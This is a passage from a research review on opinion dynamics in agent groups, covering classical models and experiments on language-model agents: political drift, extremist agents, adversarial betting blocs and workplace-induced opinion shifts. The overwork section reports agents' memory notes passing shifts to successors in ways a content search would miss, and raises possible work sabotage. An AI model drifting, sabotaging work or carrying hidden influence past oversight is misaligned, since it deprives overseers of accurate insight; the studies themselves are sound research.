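How often this happens is unclear. Other researchers later wrote two independent versions of the model, which agreed with each other but gave very different results from the published ones. The original summary measure can also be misleading. It squares the share of moderates that reaches each extreme and adds the squares. If 70 percent go to one extreme and the rest stay in the centre, it gives 0.49, almost the same as 0.5 for an even split between the extremes.

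*Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* describes a related model in which a single near-extreme agent attracts all the moderates if it is very sure and they are very unsure. When the extreme agent had an uncertainty of 0.1 and ten moderates had an uncertainty of 0.15, the group split into clusters instead. The proposed explanation for shifts to the extreme in human groups is that people in a heated discussion show how certain they are, which widens the perceived gap in confidence between extremists and moderates. In a calmer discussion, on this account, they hide their certainty and compromise.

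These extremists are hard to influence but can still change. Agents that never change have a simpler effect. In the voter model, where agents repeatedly copy a random neighbour, a small number of these committed agents on each side prevents consensus. If both sides have equally many, opinion stays near an even split. Quadrupling the number of committed agents halves the typical distance from that split, whatever the population size. If only one side has committed agents, the population cannot reach consensus on the other side.

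### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents are sometimes right to move outside the range of their starting beliefs. Suppose that three agents have independent signals, each twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, each agent should believe the claim with a probability of 67 percent. Together the signals favour the claim 8 to 1, so agents who pool them should be 89 percent sure, whereas averaging their beliefs would leave them at 67 percent.

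The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer when the signals are not independent. One signal that favours a claim 3 to 1 raises an agent's confidence in the claim from 50 to 75 percent. A peer that saw the same signal then reports it. If the agent treats the report as new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If it counts the signal ten times in all, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1.

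The evidence still justifies only 75 percent. If true and false claims are equally common to begin with, agents in this position will be wrong about one claim in four, although they calculate that they will be wrong about only one in about 59,000. If they all make the same mistake, the result is both extremisation and drift.

Counting a shared signal more than once can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three agents have all read a briefing that favours a claim 3 to 1, and each also has an independent private signal that favours the opposite 2 to 1. Each agent's own odds are 3/2, or 60 percent in favour. If they multiply their odds together, they get 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent, but this counts the briefing three times. Counting it once gives the correct odds of 3 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 3 to 8, which is 27 percent. Averaging would avoid the false confidence but leave them at 60 percent in favour, even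 though the combined evidence is against the claim.

An agent's own evidence can also come back to it. Suppose agent A's evidence puts its odds on a claim at 3 to 1, while agent B has no evidence and starts at even odds. In each round, both multiply their odds by what the other last reported. After one round both are at 3 to 1, which is correct. In the second round, A treats B's 3 to 1 as new evidence, although it came from A's own signal, and B counts A's report again. After four rounds, both are at 6,561 to 1.

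In André Martins's model of continuous opinions and discrete actions, agents see only whether their neighbours support or oppose a claim. Each observation shifts an agent's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives the claim, by a fixed amount, even if the neighbour has learned nothing since the last observation. When each agent sees only its neighbours on a grid, the model produces local camps with strong convictions. Shared errors weaken a majority vote because they don't cancel out.

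### Information cascades

Agents can also follow each other into error without counting any evidence twice. Two papers from 1992 showed how: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose agents decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each has a private signal that is right three times in four, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. An agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own signal. If the first two agents say yes, the third can infer that both had positive signals, which gives odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is true. A negative signal of its own would only lower the odds to 3 to 1, so it says yes either way. The fourth agent knows that the third would have said yes whatever its signal,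 so it learns nothing from that decision. It is in the same position as the third and also says yes, as does everyone after it.

If the claim is false, the first two agents both say yes with probability 1/16 and both say no with probability 9/16. Otherwise their decisions cancel, and the next two agents start again. One cascade in ten therefore settles on the wrong answer, however many agents take part. A hundred agents that pooled their private signals would almost never be wrong.

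Agents in a cascade are as confident as they should be, unlike agents that count a shared signal repeatedly. The public evidence stops at 9 to 1, and they are right nine times in ten. But the group never learns later agents' private signals, so the public evidence doesn't grow. This makes the cascade fragile, because one agent with stronger private evidence against the claim will say no, and others can learn from that. If agents instead mistake every repeated yes for another private signal, they are double counting, and their confidence grows with each agent that joins.

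### Agents that learn whom to trust

In most of these models, a fixed rule determines how much one agent heeds another. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), agents also learn how much to heed each other. Each agent has opinions on several yes-or-no issues and an estimate of how misleading every other agent is. When one agent states its opinion, the listener revises both its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

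The rule comes from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the listener's probability that a statement is true before hearing it, and *q* its probability that the speaker reports the opposite of the truth. The listener then expects to hear the statement with a probability of

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

The first term covers a true statement reported as true, and the second covers a false statement reported as true. Suppose the listener gives the statement a probability of only 20 percent.

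| Chance that the speaker reports the opposite of the truth | Belief in the statement after hearing it | Chance that this report was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 3% | 97% |

A trusted speaker changes the listener's mind but loses some of the listener's trust. A distrusted speaker pushes the listener further from the statement. Jager and Amblard had to assume this repulsion, but here it follows from distrust. The full model also tracks how certain the listener is of its opinion and of its trust in the speaker. When a message is surprising, the listener mainly revises whichever it is less sure of.

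Caticha and colleagues simulated 400 of these agents, starting from random opinions and levels of trust. Each agent heard each of the others about 500 times. Over eight such runs, the populations separated into two camps whose members agreed with and trusted one another, and distrusted the other camp. No agent had a prejudice, and no outside evidence favoured either side. Agents came to trust those they agreed with and were influenced more by those they trusted, which led to further agreement.

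The researchers then gave each of 100 agents a label, A or B, that had nothing to do with the issues. Biased agents overestimated how much they agreed with messages from their own group and underestimated how much they agreed with messages from the other. When this bias was rare or very weak, the population still split into two camps, but the camps didn't match the labels. When it was common, the population could split by label, with A and B distrusting each other and holding opposing opinions.

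When about half the agents had a strong bias, trust followed the labels but opinions did not. The correlation between opinion and label barely moved (from 0.033 to 0.034) when the researchers made the simulation 2,000 times longer, so this was not just a slow transition. When agents had the opposite bias, in favour of the other group, no stable camps formed. An agent in A would trust an agent in B that trusted a second agent in A, but the first agent distrusted the second.

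By contrast, when enough listeners overestimated the agreement in every message, whoever sent it, trust spread and the population reached consensus. Distrust spread when they underestimated it.

The split depends on how agents treat sources they distrust. In this model, a listener can learn from a speaker that is usually wrong by believing the opposite of what it says. If distrust never exceeded 50 percent, as in the middle row of the table, listeners would ignore such speakers, and nothing would push the camps apart. Caticha and colleagues also report that a simpler learning rule, which doesn't adjust to how surprising a message is, did not lead to discrimination.

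The evidence that real agents learn this way comes from single agents. For one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the predicted direction of change was right for 95 percent of 550 opinion updates and 86 percent of 712 trust updates. The researchers have not yet tested a population of such models.

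## Do groups of language-model agents drift, and in which direction?

Early experiments suggested that language-model agents end up agreeing when they talk to each other. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, cite Chuang and colleagues' *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2024) for this finding. But in newer experiments, including their own, some groups reach agreement and others stay divided, depending on the model. In the largest of these experiments, groups built on three of four models moved toward the political right.

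### A shift to the right

El and colleagues ran every combination of four small models, 60 questions and ten communication networks four times, for a total of 9,600 groups of 32 agents. They measured political direction using the 1,920 groups that discussed 12 of the political statements. Agreeing was the right-leaning answer to six of these, such as "Sanctuary city policies undermine federal immigration law", and the left-leaning answer to the other six.

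This balance matters because a model may favour one answer regardless of the question. Llama-3.1-8B did so on mathematics problems, where the share favouring one of the two answer labels fell from 39 to 16 percent during the discussions, even though each label was correct equally often.

The table shows the results for the political statements. All figures are percentages of groups, and a group counts as right-leaning if its average opinion is on the right.

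| Model | Right-leaning before discussion | Right-leaning after eight rounds | Switched from left to right | Switched from right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75 | 96 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52 | 67 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 37 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | slightly below 53 | 13 | 15 |

Nearly all the Gemma groups that started on the left ended on the right, so discussion can't have only strengthened each group's existing majority. That would have kept every group on the side where it started. Most GPT-4o-mini groups started on the left, but the model's groups still moved right overall, so the starting lean doesn't predict the direction of drift.

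Repeated questioning can't explain the shift. The agents had no memory, and each round's prompt contained only their persona, the statement and the latest messages. Without the messages, the prompt would have been the same as at the start, and an agent's answers would have varied only by chance.

The size of the shift is less certain, because 12 statements are a small sample. Each statement accounts for 40 of a model's 480 groups, or about 8 percentage points, so a change on one statement could produce GPT-4o-mini's whole shift. Gemma's would require changes on at least three. El and colleagues also kept only statements on which a model's answers varied a lot when they asked it repeatedly, and they told the agents to answer without reasoning first. The results may not apply to topics on which a model has a firm view, or to agents that reason before they vote.

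The measure also depends only on which side of zero a group's average falls, so a shift from −0.05 to 0.05 counts as a switch, just like a shift from −0.9 to 0.9.

### A rule for the next vote

El and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict each agent's next vote. In their random networks, some connections were friendly and others unfriendly. An agent's prompt listed messages from sources that its persona tended to agree with separately from messages from sources it tended to disagree with. In a slightly simplified notation, the rule is

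probability of voting +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), where *h* = *a* × *F* + *b* × *U* + *g*

*F* is the number of friendly neighbours at +1 minus the number at −1, and *U* is the same difference among unfriendly neighbours. The weights *a* and *b* measure how strongly each kind of neighbour influences the agent, and *g* is the agent's own leaning on the question. Here an agent's neighbours only change the odds of it taking each position, whereas under the averaging rules described earlier they determine its new position exactly.

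Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.2 and *g* is −0.5. With no messages, the agent has a 38 percent probability of voting +1. If two of its three friendly neighbours and its one unfriendly neighbour are at +1, then *h* is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5, or 0.7, and the probability rises to 67 percent. If the third friendly neighbour is also at +1, the probability is 94 percent.

El and colleagues estimated the weights from votes on half the questions and tested the rule on the other half. The weight on friendly neighbours was between 0.99 and 3.03 across models and types of question, while the weight on unfriendly ones never exceeded 0.73. On political statements, only GPT-4o-mini had a clearly negative weight on unfriendly neighbours (−0.47), meaning it moved away from them. The other models moved slightly toward such neighbours or hardly responded. Because friendly messages pull agents together more strongly than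 unfriendly ones push them apart, two opposed camps are hard to sustain under these conditions.

The rule also explains why opinions became stronger. As an agent's neighbours come to agree, its own vote becomes more predictable, and it then influences its neighbours more consistently in the same direction. El and colleagues checked this by dividing *h* by a number they call the temperature, so that votes become more random as the temperature rises. Simulated groups stayed near an even split at high temperatures, but groups of every model settled into strong opinions at the temperature that matched the real agents.

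But the rule doesn't explain why political opinions moved right, because it uses only which side each neighbour is on and ignores the content of the messages. On mathematics problems, El and colleagues estimated separate weights for neighbours with correct and incorrect answers, and found that friendly neighbours with the correct answer had more influence in all four models. They did not do the same for left-leaning and right-leaning neighbours. Right-leaning messages may have been more persuasive to these models, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

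A group's outcome also depends partly on chance. The four runs with the same personas, question and network often ended differently, for example with a clear majority in one and an even split in another. When El and colleagues started the rule from only the opening votes, it predicted the later votes with 61 to 77 percent accuracy, where chance is again 50 percent.

They also tested the rule on groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule predicted the next vote on political statements with 82 percent accuracy on the same measure. This makes the rule more credible for recent models, but it is not evidence that these models also shift to the right.

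### A preference that appears only in groups

A group can develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) demonstrated this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds but did not know it belonged to a population.

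With ten letters to choose from, every population settled on a single letter. For three of the four models, this happened within 15 rounds (a round is about one turn per agent, on average). Some letters won far more often than others, though in theory each should win equally often. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every turn, so its order can't be the reason.

They traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time on their first turn, when their record was empty, which is too close to half to count as a preference. They chose it 48.7 percent of the time on their second turn and 56.3 percent on their third. Agents kept a letter that had just matched and usually changed one that had not, but after a mixed record they treated the two letters differently.

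For example, after an agent had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, it chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped in this history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would give the same figure in both cases. Once M became slightly more common, agents that played it matched their partners more often and kept playing it, until the whole population used it.

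This could cause a shift like the one El and colleagues observed, but the comparison is limited because the letters carry no meaning and the agents earned points for matching. Agents in a political discussion don't have that incentive to follow each other.

### The same agents without discussion

Agents that remember their own answers can change their positions without hearing from other agents. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues measured how much of the change in a group comes from discussion and how much would have happened without it.

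Each group had ten agents running on the same model. Every agent received a one-sentence persona and a starting position on government subsidies for electric cars, from −1 (wasteful) to +1 (urgent). In each of 20 rounds, the agents read everyone's statements from the previous round, wrote a new statement and rated six claims from 1 to 7. Three claims supported subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score 0. Each agent's prompt also included its own recent scores.

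The researchers ran each of six models five times. Dispersion started at 0.47 and fell in all six, to between 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. As a control, they kept the personas, questionnaire and reminders but removed the statements, so the agents neither wrote nor read anything about the issue between surveys. The table compares final dispersion with and without discussion for four of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures without discussion are derived from the effects the study reports.

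| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

Comparing agents' differences only at the start and end of a discussion gives the wrong estimate of peer influence for all four models. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they worked alone as when they discussed. Claude Sonnet 5 agents converged less during discussion than they would have without it. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when left alone, so the effect of discussion was twice as large as the observed fall in their differences, from 0.47 to 0.34. For GPT-5.6 Sol agents, discussion accounts for slightly less than half of the fall in differences.

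Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that agents in the control neither read nor wrote statements. An agent that argues for a position in writing may hold it more firmly, so the last column measures the effect of the whole discussion, not only the influence of other agents.

Dispersion also doesn't indicate direction. The study's best hint of a common direction comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. In four of five runs, the formula that best described its agents had them all moving toward the same point. A different formula fit better on a second issue, so this is weak evidence of drift.

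### Firm personas and group labels

Peer influence is easier to see when agents start with firm positions. In another version, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the ten agents committed personas on opposite sides of the issue. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds with all five models.

With discussion, the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps, with final dispersions of 0.75 and 0.71. GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme, moving from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. Claude Sonnet 5 agents stayed partly divided, at 0.50. GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 0.39, compared with 0.58 without discussion, and Claude Opus 5 ended at 0.18, compared with 0.41. Only 60 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side. Every agent had kept its side without discussion, which is good evidence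 that discussion caused the changes of side.

The researchers also tried to divide the groups with labels. Each agent received a label that matched its starting position, read a summary of each labelled group's view and gave more weight to its own group. The GPT-4.1 agents polarised, and their dispersion rose from 0.47 to 0.58. For the other five models, dispersion fell or stayed at its starting level.

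But GPT-4.1 agents had reached 0.60 with no discussion, so the labels may have cancelled the moderating effect of discussion instead of driving the agents further apart than they would have gone alone.

In another version, agents read all the statements, named the peers they took seriously, and then heard only those peers. GPT-4.1 agents tended to pick peers who agreed with them. The peers they dropped were on average 0.49 further from their own position than the peers they kept, and the group ended at a dispersion of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. Classical models have to assume that agents ignore distant opinions, but GPT-4.1 agents did so without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents showed no such preference, and their groups still converged.

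No group that started neutral polarised on its own. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore claim only that, in some models, discussion can preserve or deepen existing divisions.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the four-day working week as the issue, the six models came out in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The broad pattern also appeared in groups of 20 agents over 40 rounds. However, both issues concern economic policy, and each result is based on only three to five runs.

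### How few committed agents can move a group

In these experiments, any agent could switch letters. Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had already agreed on one letter, so that every agent remembered only successful matches, and added committed agents that always played the other letter.

The whole population switched letters if there were enough committed agents; otherwise, the ordinary agents mostly kept theirs. The threshold ranged from 2 percent of the population (one agent in 48) for Llama-3-70B to 67 percent, a majority, for Llama-2-70B. In an earlier experiment with human players, the threshold was about 25 percent.

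Much of this range comes from which letter the population was already using. Letters that tended to win when populations started from scratch were harder to replace. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the letter that tended to lose even without any committed agents. A low threshold can therefore reflect an unstable convention rather than a persuasive minority.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, applied the idea to opinions. They put 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours, and described a financial crisis modelled on the collapse of the US mortgage market. The agents rated their own attitudes from 1 to 7, including how likely they were to withdraw their savings, sell their investments and pass on rumours about failing banks. One, five or ten of the agents were extremists, whose prompt fixed their answers at the end of the scale and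 told them to urge others to withdraw their money and to spread alarming rumours.

The table shows the average change over the four attitudes that the study reports in detail. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Extremists | Share of the population | Change among all agents | Change among ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +2.80 | +2.79 |
| 5 | 5% | +2.83 | +2.80 |
| 10 | 10% | +2.83 | +2.76 |

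The average among ordinary agents rose from about 3.6 to about 6.4. The last column excludes the extremists because their fixed answers raise the overall average even if no other agent changes. By this measure, ten extremists had no more effect than one.

This could mean that a single extremist is enough to spread panic, or that the panic had little to do with the extremists. Chen and colleagues compared the final answers with a survey taken before any interaction, and did not run the same crisis with 104 ordinary agents. The agents read about a crisis and wrote a diary after every round, which they reread in the next, so they might have grown more alarmed on their own. The control of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues shows that agents with a memory can change a great deal without any discussion. A single extremist also had only about six neighbours, so its views could reach the rest of the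 population only if other agents passed them on.

The choice of model mattered more than the number of extremists. In a second scenario, about a congressional election, five extremists claimed the vote was rigged. Ordinary agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus ended 2.7 to 2.8 points closer to the extremists. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points toward the extremists in the first round but ended 0.7 points from where they had started. A study that stopped after one round would have found all four models equally easy to influence.

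Chen and colleagues did include a control when they had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran the same population with and without extremists, which in this game always refused to cooperate. With extremists present, the share of cooperative moves fell from 95 to 83 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 78 to 65 percent for GLM-4.7.

Part of that fall is automatic. If five of the 104 agents never cooperate, as in the study's default set-up, they lower overall cooperation by 4 or 5 percentage points on their own. The ordinary agents would then have reduced their own cooperation by about 8 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and 9 with GLM-4.7. This is the study's clearest evidence that a few stubborn agents change how others behave. The effect is much smaller than the one in the crisis, and some of it is self-defence, since agents that had cooperated with an extremist lost points in the game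 and stopped trusting it.

### Drift caused by the work itself

An agent's stated opinions can also shift because of the work it does. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) told each agent it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent worked alone and did not discuss its opinions with the others.

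The researchers varied four conditions independently:

- **Work:** a manager either accepted the summary quickly, or rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong.
- **Pay:** the four workers earned the same, or their pay differed because of performance, a coin flip or a rule that favoured a system operated by a human.
- **Tone:** the manager was respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** some agents learned that weak performers might be "shut down and replaced", while others heard nothing about consequences.

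Afterwards, each agent filled in a questionnaire about politics and work. Pay and how the manager treated them made no large difference, but repetitive work did. Agents whose summaries the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, support for redistribution and labour unions also rose.

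These shifts were 2 to 5 percent of the scale's range, or at most about a third of a point on a 1-to-7 scale. Hall and colleagues point out that this is large relative to the normal variation in answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the biggest difference was 0.6 standard deviations. So the effect is easy to detect across many sessions but would be hard to notice in any single one.

Whether this counts as drift depends on what the agents had reason to conclude. An agent whose manager rejects good work without explanation has evidence about that manager, and perhaps about the firm, but not about whether society needs restructuring.

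The groups El and colleagues studied mostly moved right, whereas repetitive work made agents more critical of the existing order and moved one model left on economic questions. The experiments used different models and questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but together they don't support the idea that language models drift toward one political side.

Each agent worked alone, but the result also matters for groups. If a company assigns the same tedious task to thousands of agents, the task may act like a shared signal, shifting all their opinions the same way without any agent influencing another. Hall and colleagues warn that a company with agents in many different jobs is in effect running many such experiments without seeing the results.

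An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, but many systems let agents save notes for later sessions, which could carry the effect over. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. They then gave the notes to new agents, all of which had the easy version of the job. On average, agents expressed more radical views if their note came from a predecessor with repetitive work.

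The notes rarely mentioned politics. They described the working conditions, and in one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". An operator who searched the notes for political content would therefore miss most of the text that passed the shift on. Hall and colleagues call the follow-up preliminary because it was small. They also instructed agents to record the most important things they had noticed or realised, which invites descriptions of the experience as well as advice about the task.

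A common objection is that the agents were playing a role. Language models learn from text in which people with dull jobs and unreasonable managers complain about the system, so a prompt describing such a job will produce similar complaints. On this view, the agents have no political attitudes that could drift. Some of the agents' writing also showed awareness of being in a study, which may have shifted their answers toward what the researchers seemed to expect.

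Hall and colleagues accept that "roleplaying" is an accurate description but argue that it makes little practical difference, because an agent that decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants will act in whatever role its context has produced. Its decisions may change if working conditions change that role.

The reply has merit, because a rejected claimant is no better off if the agent was only playing a role. But it assumes that the role affects decisions as well as questionnaire answers, and the experiment measured only what the agents wrote. A shift of a third of a point in stated opinion might change many borderline decisions or none. Hall and colleagues suggest that agents that consider the system unfair may also neglect or sabotage their work, and plan to test this in later experiments.

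## Do agents that vote or bet on proposals form blocs?

Copies of one language model can vote as a bloc even if they never communicate, because they have the same training and often read the same text. A question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Communication can strengthen the bloc, for instance when agents already share a piece of information but treat each repetition by a peer as new evidence.

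### How many independent voters a group is worth

The effective number of voters measures how much information a correlated group carries. For *N* agents whose errors have the same variance and the same correlation *r* between every pair, it is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

If each agent's error has variance *v*, the average of *N* independent errors has variance *v* / *N*. Positively correlated errors cancel less. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*. Dividing *v* by this variance gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally imprecise.

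Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 therefore count as 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 40 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

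Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose eleven voters are each right 70 percent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. If they instead all give the same answer on 70 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest, each voter is still right 70 percent of the time, but the correlation between voters is 0.70 and the majority is right only 77 percent of the time. Even an unlimited number of such voters would be right only 79 percent of the time.

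### A betting market made of copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation among agents that bet. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is right, and the share price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it is. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right answer and one wrong one.

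A program sold the shares and set the price by a formula. If traders have bought *q*₁ shares of answer 1 and *q*₂ shares of answer 2, then

price of answer 1 = e^(*q*₁/100) / (e^(*q*₁/100) + e^(*q*₂/100))

Each purchase raised the price of the next share. An agent saw the current prices, then stated its answer and confidence. It bet only if its confidence was above the price, and it spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference, up to 95 percent.

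Suppose both answers start at a price of 0.50, and every agent has $100 and is 90 percent confident in answer 1. The first agent spends $40 and moves answer 1's price to 0.66. The second spends about $24 and moves it to 0.74, and the third moves it to 0.78. The price keeps climbing toward 0.90 as more agents trade. It climbs just as fast whether the agents are all repeating the same misconception or each has its own evidence.

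Each trial had 50 questions with three rounds of trading per question, and agents kept their winnings from one question to the next. The table shows averages over five trials, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Agents | Accuracy of the market | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% ± 1.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% ± 4.0 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% ± 2.8 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% ± 5.8 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% ± 1.5 | 1.48 |

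Begin and colleagues conclude that a market of ten agents is less accurate than a single agent. They base this on another set of runs, in which the market scored 67.6 percent, but the margin of error was 5.2 points, so the two may be equally accurate. It is safer to conclude that the extra copies brought no measurable benefit.

The agents saw the price before they bet, so they could have picked up each other's errors from it. This can explain only a small part of the correlation between their errors, which was 0.70 among honest traders in the markets and still 0.59 when copies of the same model answered alone.

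### What training and mixing do to the correlation

Developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers, and many then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared models from just before and just after DPO.

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
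|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The two Tulu comparisons are good evidence that DPO makes copies of a model err together. The Princeton comparison is less informative because that model did little better than guessing before DPO, and guesses don't correlate.

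Groups would not necessarily decide better with less-trained models. Copies of one model differ only in the random draws that select each word, so the correlation mostly measures how consistently the model repeats itself. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would have a correlation of 1 and might still be very accurate. The larger Tulu model became 10 points more accurate as its copies became more alike.

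When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness of ten agents from a low setting to a very high one, the agents became more independent by becoming more erratic. The effective number of independent agents among the ten rose from 1.2 to 3.4, but the accuracy of the answers fell from 71 to 62 percent.

Mixing models at least partly avoids this trade-off. Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues estimated that a mixed group of ten has an effective number of about 2.2 or 2.3. They seem to have applied the lower correlation to every pair, which would require ten different models. With five agents on Llama and five on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 20 of the 45 pairs would still share a model, and the reported correlations would give an effective number of about 1.9.

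Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number from about 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy was 73.2 percent with roles and 70.4 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error.

These results all come from two-choice questions with known answers. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlation, because it targets misconceptions that models learn from the same text. The agents in this market followed a fixed betting rule and were nearly always 90 to 100 percent confident, whether or not they were right. Traders in real markets, by contrast, forecast future events, can look for news that others have missed, and adapt their strategy to the price. Begin and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so the size of the correlation among current frontier models is unknown.

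### What a bloc can do to a vote

A bloc doesn't need a majority to decide most votes. Suppose 20 of 100 voters always vote together and the other 80 each decide by a coin flip. The bloc needs 51 votes, so it wins if at least 31 of the 80 agree with it. On average 40 will, and the bloc wins about 98 percent of the time. A bloc of 10 would win about 83 percent of the time, and a bloc of 5 about 66 percent.

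The share a bloc needs shrinks as the electorate grows, because voters who choose by coin flip split more evenly in a large group. Among 10,000 voters, a bloc of 200, or 2 percent of the electorate, also wins about 98 percent of votes.

Real voters don't choose at random. Suppose 20 of 100 voters form a bloc that backs the wrong answer, while the other 80 vote independently and each have a 60 percent chance of backing the right one. The wrong answer then wins about 63 percent of the time. If all 100 voted independently with 60 percent accuracy, the right answer would win 97 percent of the time. A second bloc of similar size on the other side could cancel out the first.

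Begin and colleagues put hostile blocs into their market by instructing some agents to identify the truth and bet against it. With nine such adversaries and one honest trader, the market was right 60 percent of the time, while a group of the same composition that debated the answer was right 44 percent of the time.

In another test, the adversaries skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. With eight adversaries and two honest traders, this rule raised accuracy from 55 to 77 percent. Begin and colleagues interpret this as adversaries deterring themselves, since overturning a confident market is expensive.

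A less encouraging explanation is that the skipping rule used the correct answer, which a real manipulator may not know. The result was also higher than in markets with no adversaries, probably because the adversaries shared the honest traders' misconceptions. An adversary that bet against its own belief was betting on the right answer whenever the model was wrong about a question. When the model was right, the honest traders pushed up the price and the adversaries stayed out.

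### One trader with a lot of money

In a betting market, one rich trader can have as much influence as a bloc. In 2024 the prediction market Polymarket traced a $45 million bet on Donald Trump to a French national, and the bet temporarily raised the price of contracts on a Trump victory. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studied how long such distortions last, using simulated bettors that follow fixed rules.

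Each bettor receives a noisy private signal of the true state of public opinion in every period and updates its valuation:

new valuation = (1 − *s*) × signal + *s* × old valuation

The bettor's stubbornness is *s*. When *s* is 0.3, the average in the basic set-up, an error of 0.20 shrinks to 0.06 after one accurate signal and to about 0.02 after two. When *s* is 0.9, the error is still 0.07 after ten accurate signals. The bettor then buys or sells according to its valuation, budget and risk tolerance, and the price moves with net demand.

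Smart and colleagues added a whale, a large bettor with a biased valuation. The whale shifted the price in proportion to both its share of the money and the size of its bias, but the other bettors soon corrected the price over a wide range of settings. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or herded by treating the market price as information.

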